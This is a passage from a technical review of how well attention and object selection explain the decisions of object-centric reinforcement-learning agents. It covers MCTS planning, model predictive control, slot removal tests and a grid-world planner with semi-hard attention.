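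### Scores trained or checked against an outcome

An experiment on world models in *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) shows how a learned selection can go wrong when training does not measure effects. The experiment simulated four objects that influenced one another in a ring, and three nuisance slots that played no part in this process. Each action pushed one object. The model had to learn a mask that identified the slot the action entered, and later layers passed the effect from slot to slot. The nuisance slots were strongly correlated with the action during training, and the test reversed this correlation.

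When Resani and Shi only encouraged the mask to be sparse, it selected a nuisance slot in every test case. Training the model to predict the action's effect did not fix this, because the later layers could move the effect wherever it was needed. Resani and Shi then ran the simulator twice from the same state, once with the action and once with a reference action, and trained the mask on which slot changed first. They also lowered the mask's temperature to make it sharper. The mask then selected the right object in 99.95% of cases, but they did not test the temperature change separately. The model with the lowest prediction error had no such mask, so accurate prediction did not show that a model had located the action.

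The experiment concerns where an action affects the world, whereas STICA's scores concern which objects affect the action. STICA also does not force its scores to select a single slot. The result is still relevant because both designs combine a learned selection with later mixing. If an agent can solve the task with the wrong slot selected, success at the task does not correct the selection.

Relevance scores can also be checked after training. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) trains a linear probe on each slot to predict the action, and ranks the slots by how well it does so. The ranking correlated strongly with how well a policy could imitate the demonstrated behaviour from the chosen slots, and only policies using the top-ranked slots had any success. This supports using the probe scores to measure which slots contain useful information. It doesn't show whether an existing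 agent uses that information, but it does test the scores against imitation performance rather than a viewer's expectations.

For STICA, the equivalent check would be to compare each causality score with the effect of removing the slot, which requires masking the slot for every token in all ten layers. Setting the slot's score to 0 does not remove it. In the example with the button and the cube, setting the button's score to 0 stops the output token from reading the button's slot directly, but it also raises the factor with which the cube's slot reads the button from 0.18 to 0.9. Information about the button could then reach the output token through the cube's slot, so the action might hardly change even if it depended entirely on the button.

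## Agents that choose by simulating futures

STICA uses causality scores in the network that computes the action, while COMET uses similar scores in networks that only guide a search. Before each move, COMET simulates actions in its world model and compares the resulting futures, so its choice depends on dozens of passes through several networks. An attention map of the current image covers only the first of these passes.

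### Planning in training and planning before a move

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes background planning from decision-time planning. A background planner, such as SOLD or STICA, uses its world model to improve itself and typically acts without consulting the model. If SOLD's actor has learned on imagined trajectories to steer around a block, what it learned is stored only in its parameters. The actor's readout weights can mislead, but they come from the single pass that computes the arm's command.

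A decision-time planner chooses its next action by running its model. This can help in situations that training did not cover, which is why *Slot-MPC* uses planning instead of a policy that stays fixed after training. But planning also makes the action harder to explain, because a chain of predictions lies between the current image and the decision.

### How a search can reverse a preference

COMET uses Monte Carlo tree search in the style of MuZero, an earlier agent that plans with a learned model. The slots of the current image form the root of a tree. The policy network gives each action from the root a prior probability. Each simulation starts at the root and moves down the tree, favouring actions with a high prior, a high average return in earlier simulations and few visits.

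When a simulation reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that state, the world model predicts the next slots and the reward. The value network estimates the return from there, and the search adds the result to the averages of all actions on the path. Promising actions therefore collect more visits. After a fixed number of simulations, the search turns the visit counts $N(a)$ at the root into probabilities:

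$$p(a)=\frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the agent favours the most visited action. Vakhitov and colleagues train the policy network to match the resulting action probabilities, and MuZero-style agents also sample their actions from them.

Suppose the robot can push a cube straight towards a marker (action A) or first go around it (action B). The policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. The search runs 50 simulations, of which 12 begin with A and 38 with B. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 12/50 = 0.24 for A and 38/50 = 0.76 for B. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares the counts, and B's probability rises to 0.91.

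The policy network's readout weights at the root reflect its preference for A. They may highlight the cube and the marker, which could help explain why a direct push looked good at first. But the agent will probably choose B because of what it found during the search.

Such reversals should become rarer as the policy network learns to imitate the search. A developer could count how often the two still favour different actions. In those cases, the policy network's attention map concerns an action that the search rejected. Even when the two agree, the map may be wrong, because the network may have learned a shortcut to the same answer. For example, it could favour B whenever a block is in view, while the search favours B only when the block is in the way.

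The policy network has more influence when actions are continuous. A search can't try every possible movement of an arm, so in these tasks COMET compares a sample of candidate actions. EfficientZeroV2, a related agent without slots, draws its candidates partly from the current policy. If no candidate moves the arm left, the search can't choose to move it left, however good that would be. In agents that draw candidates from the policy, the policy network's attention may help explain which actions the search considered, though not why it chose one of them.

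### Looking for the decision in imagined scenes

The value network also has readout weights, but at the root they apply to a single estimate for the current scene, which does not distinguish A from B. Comparing A and B depends on the estimates for imagined scenes, so one could draw a map of the weights for each of the 50 simulations and compare the maps from simulations that begin with A to the maps from those that begin with B.

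Even that comparison can miss the reason. Suppose the world model predicts that the cube will jam against a block after A and pass it after B. The value network has a single attention head, which gives the cube and the block a weight of 0.5 each in both imagined scenes. The cube's value is 0.8 in both. The block's value is −0.4 when the cube is jammed and 0.6 when the way is clear. The estimated returns are then

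$$0.5\cdot0.8+0.5\cdot(-0.4)=0.2\quad\text{after A},\qquad 0.5\cdot0.8+0.5\cdot0.6=0.7\quad\text{after B}.$$

The block's slot accounts for the entire difference between the two futures, but the attention weights are the same in both, so subtracting one attention map from the other would give zero for every slot. Multiplying each weight by its value would reveal the block in this example. In a network with more layers, mixing and later layers would cause the same problems for this measure as for any other of its kind.

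A removal test does not require choosing an attention map. The researcher deletes the block's slot from the root, runs the whole search again and compares the visit counts. If the counts change from 12 and 38 to 35 and 15, the probability of choosing B falls from 0.76 to 0.30, so the choice depended on the block.

The researcher could then hide the block from one network at a time to find out where it matters. If hiding it from the policy network changes little but hiding it from the world model reverses the choice, the agent avoided A because of the world model's predictions, not the policy network's initial output. Some searches use random numbers to pick actions, so both runs should use the same random numbers.

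The test would also work for an agent that has no readout weights. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* presents ObjectZero, an earlier agent whose policy and value networks compute a vector for every slot, sum these vectors and pass the result through a small network. ObjectZero learned to reach objects and lift blocks about as well as EfficientZeroV2. An agent can therefore plan with slots without the kind of attention that SOLD's developers display.

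### Reading a decision from distances to a goal

*Slot-MPC* presents an agent that receives a picture of the desired result instead of a reward. Its encoder turns the current image and the goal image into slots. A policy trained to imitate a small set of expert demonstrations proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the slots at the end of that sequence. The agent pairs each predicted slot with a goal slot so that the total distance is as small as possible, then changes the actions to reduce the remaining distance. It carries out only the first action and plans again from the next image.

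This procedure, called model predictive control, has no output token that reads the slots. Its objective, however, is already a sum over objects:

$$J=\sum_k \lVert \hat s_k-g_k\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat s_k$ is a predicted slot and $g_k$ is the goal slot paired with it. A viewer could list each object's share of $J$, but an object with a large share may not influence the action. For example, if a lamp is on in the goal image and off in the room, its slot may contribute most of the distance even though no movement of the arm can change that contribution.

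The gradient of each term with respect to the action is more informative, because the agent can use it to improve its plan. Suppose the action is one number, with positive values moving the arm to the right. The gradient is −3 for the cube's term, +1 for the gripper's and 0 for the lamp's. They add up to −2, and since the agent moves against the gradient, it shifts the action to the right. The cube's term contributes a shift to the right, and the gripper's term contributes a smaller shift to the left.

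If the agent uses plain gradient descent and the pairs stay the same, this division can cover the whole optimisation. Each update is a sum of one contribution per slot, so adding up a slot's contributions over all updates gives its exact share of the total change, which attention weights do not provide.

The distances to the goal do not explain the proposal from which the optimisation started. If the policy proposes a movement of 0.50 and the optimisation raises it to 0.55, the distances explain only the increase of 0.05. A different proposal might also have led to another route around an obstacle, since gradient descent finds a good plan near its starting point, which may not be the best one.

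The terms can also assign an influence to the wrong object. If a block stands between the cube and its goal, the world model may predict that the cube will stop at the block. The block is already in the right place, so its term is zero. Its effect on the plan is counted in the cube's term, because the cube's predicted position depends on the block. Finding that effect requires removing the block's slot and optimising the actions again.

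The pairing of slots can also be part of the decision. With two identical red cubes and two goal positions, the pairing determines which cube the arm should take to which position. A small change in the scene could swap the pairs and send the arm to the other cube. The distances within the original pairs would not be enough to predict this switch.

*Slot-MPC* also tests a version that samples many action sequences and averages the best ones, giving more weight to those with a lower cost. The cost of each sampled sequence still has one term per slot, so a developer could check which objects raised the cost of the rejected sequences, even though this version has no gradients to divide among the slots.

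### Attention inside the world model

Slot-MPC and COMET both predict the next slots with transformers, which also have attention weights. COMET combines the action with each slot separately, so the cube and the block get different versions of the same action. The token for the cube's version attends to the slots of the current and earlier steps, and its output predicts the cube's next slot.

As with SOLD's world model, a map of these weights describes a prediction, and much of what the agent has to predict is irrelevant to its choice. If two distractors are about to collide, the world model should attend strongly from one to the other, even though the collision may not matter to the task. A map can also miss an interaction that does matter to the choice. In the example with the cube and the block, the important interaction occurs only in the predicted future after A. Someone who inspects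 the predicted future after B, the action the agent takes, will see the arm going around the block and may find no interaction between the block and the cube.

The predicted reward is harder to trace. COMET adds up the outputs for all slots and computes the reward from the sum, so no attention weights assign the reward to an object. Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that their relevance scores let planning concentrate on relevant parts of the scene, but the scores affect only the policy and value networks. The world model still predicts every slot in every simulation. They mention extending the mechanism to the world model as future work.

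### An agent that simulates only selected objects

An earlier agent does make the selection inside its world model. The planner in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) picks a few objects for each action and simulates only what happens to them. The idea comes from a theory that human conscious thought handles only a few elements of a situation at a time.

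The agent navigates an 8 by 8 grid and treats each cell as an object. Because these objects are cells rather than learned slots, each vector represents a known part of the scene. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. Reaching the green goal earns a reward of 1, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward.

To simulate an action, the agent compares a set of learned queries, combined with the action, with all 64 cells. Each query keeps its $k$ largest attention weights, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest:

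$$a'_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a_i}{\sum_{j\in\text{top-}k}a_j}&\text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\[2mm]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $k=2$, for example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.57, 0.43, 0 and 0. Zhao and colleagues call this semi-hard attention because it excludes most objects but still assigns relative weights to the rest.

Each of the $k$ queries produces one vector, a mixture of the cells it kept. A transformer predicts how these vectors change after the action, and another network uses them to predict the reward and whether the episode ends. The agent then writes the changes back into the full set of 64 cells and starts the next simulated step from there. It simulates at most five steps before each move and takes the first action of the most promising path.

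Zhao and colleagues first tried either fully including or fully excluding each object, which they expected to be easier to interpret. This approach failed because the agent had to understand the effects of its actions to pick the right objects, but could learn those effects only if it picked the right objects often enough. With semi-hard attention, the agent could learn both together.

### Results in unfamiliar layouts

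Every episode used a new layout. During training, the agent started at the left or right edge and had to reach the opposite one, with lava placed at a difficulty setting of 0.35. The tests used layouts turned by 90 degrees and difficulty settings of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Each agent trained for 2.5 million steps, and Zhao and colleagues repeated every experiment 20 times.

On layouts like those in training, the agent performed about as well as both the same planner without selection and an agent without a world model. On the turned layouts, it did better than both at every difficulty. Of the four values of $k$ tested (2, 4, 8 and 16), 4 and 8 gave the best results, and all four did better than no selection. Semi-hard attention also did better than soft attention.

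The advantage persisted in other versions of the task, including one where the cells changed colour at random and one where the agent had to fetch a key before it could open a chest. In the key version, predicting the result of stepping onto the chest also required information about the key. As the grids grew from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 cells, the agent with selection lost less performance than the planner without it.

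These experiments support the claim that a world model can generalise better by ignoring most objects. But the conditions are favourable, since each action changes only one or two cells and the encoder doesn't have to find the objects.

In the turned layouts, a search that expanded branches at random did much better than one that expanded the branch with the highest estimated value. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the value estimates did not generalise well. This matters for explanation too, because the value network caused the most trouble but does not select objects, so it is harder to tell what information it uses than it is for the part of the agent that does.

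### Checking the selected cells against the simulator

Because the rules of the grid are known, Zhao and colleagues could compare the selection with the cells relevant to each simulated step. They counted a cell as relevant if it changed during the step or affected the reward or whether the episode ended. With $k$ at 4, 8 and 16, the selection covered almost all relevant cells from early in training, in both familiar and turned layouts.

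The result is weaker than it sounds because the agent may be selecting much of the grid. Each of the $k$ queries keeps $k$ cells, and Zhao notes that the queries may choose different ones, so the selection can contain from $k$ to $k^2$ cells. With $k=8$, the maximum is 64, the whole grid. With $k=4$ it is 16, a quarter of the grid, but the selector has several attention heads and each can choose different cells. Full coverage would be impressive if the agent selected 5 cells but trivial if it selected 60. Reporting the average number of selected cells would show which case is closer.

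Like recall in the driving study, coverage does not penalise irrelevant selections. The published pictures, from an agent with $k=2$, show several of these. When this agent considered turning left, it selected its own cell and the goal. When it considered turning right, it also selected a lava cell to its right. Turning changes only the agent's own cell, so neither the goal nor the lava was relevant.

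In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described the agent as paying attention to the lava while trying to turn right, and said they could not interpret its attention to the goal. In the thesis, Zhao calls the attention to other cells during turns "quite random". A simple explanation is that the selector makes every query keep two cells, even if only one matters. A viewer who saw only the picture might have assumed, without good reason, that the agent was checking for danger before it turned.

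When the agent considered stepping forward, it correctly selected the cell in front of it. The selection therefore seems most informative when an action requires as many objects as the selector must pick.

### What it means for an object to be left out

If no query selects a lava cell, an attention weight of exactly zero seems to guarantee that the cell's contents do not enter the prediction for that simulated step, which ordinary attention cannot do. The guarantee depends on keeping the cells separate until the selection. Zhao warns against mixing their contents with self-attention before then, because every selected vector would be a mixture of all objects.

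In the grid, the encoder processes each cell on its own, so the selected vectors carry no information about excluded objects. For camera images, Zhao and colleagues propose taking the objects from the output of a convolutional network. Neighbouring features would then overlap, and a selected vector could carry information about an excluded object next to it. SOLD's slots would have the same problem, because they exchange information in the encoder.

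Even in the grid, an excluded cell can affect the selection. A query keeps the cells with the highest scores, so whether it keeps one cell depends on the scores of the others. If a goal is narrowly excluded because a lava cell scores higher, removing the lava would bring the goal into the simulation.

More importantly, the guarantee does not extend to the decision. After each simulated step, the agent pastes the changes back into all 64 cells, and the value network reads all of them, mixing them through three transformer layers before averaging. Zhao explains that the value network has no selection step of its own because a good estimate must account for objects that will matter later, even if they don't matter for the current step.

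Suppose the agent faces a free cell with lava just beyond it. To simulate a step forward, the agent selects its own cell and the free one, and correctly predicts the move without using the lava. The value network then evaluates the predicted scene, including the lava, and estimates a return of 0.3, compared with 0.8 after a turn. The agent therefore turns because of the lava, even though it did not select the lava's cell. If the search had gone one step further, the agent might have selected that cell, so a complete explanation would have to list the selected cells for every step of every simulated path.

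An object excluded from a prediction is irrelevant to that prediction but may still be the reason for the action. The guarantee of irrelevance would cover the decision only if the agent compared only paths that ended in the goal or in lava and predicted every reward from selected cells. The excluded cells would also have to have no effect on which cells were selected or which paths the agent simulated.

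Zhao later extended selection to the estimates used for comparing plans. The thesis presents Skipper, a planner that generates a few intermediate states, called checkpoints, and searches for a good route through them. To estimate how much reward each leg of the route will bring and how long it will take, Skipper uses only the parts of the scene that it selects for that leg. In most of the experiments, it handled unfamiliar layouts significantly better than the methods Zhao compared it with. An excluded object has fewer ways to affect Skipper's choice, but it could still influence the checkpoints, because the network that proposes them depends on the current state.

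The thesis also describes a different risk for anyone who explains a plan. Many planning agents pursue imagined states that they can never reach, and Zhao trained an additional network to reject such targets. Without that network, an attention map could correctly show which objects the agent's plan depended on even though the plan aimed at an impossible future. The explanation would be faithful to the plan, and an engineer would need it to find the fault, but it would describe the agent's imagined states more accurately than its actual surroundings.

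Selection gives a stronger guarantee when it comes directly before the action. A 2020 agent by Tang and colleagues acts on a few selected image patches. If the part of such an agent that chooses the action receives only those patches, an unselected patch can affect the action only by changing which patches the agent selects, or through the memory of an earlier frame. A slot-based actor would have to select slots before any layer in which they exchange information to give the same guarantee. As with STICA's scores, this would make odd-one-out tasks difficult.
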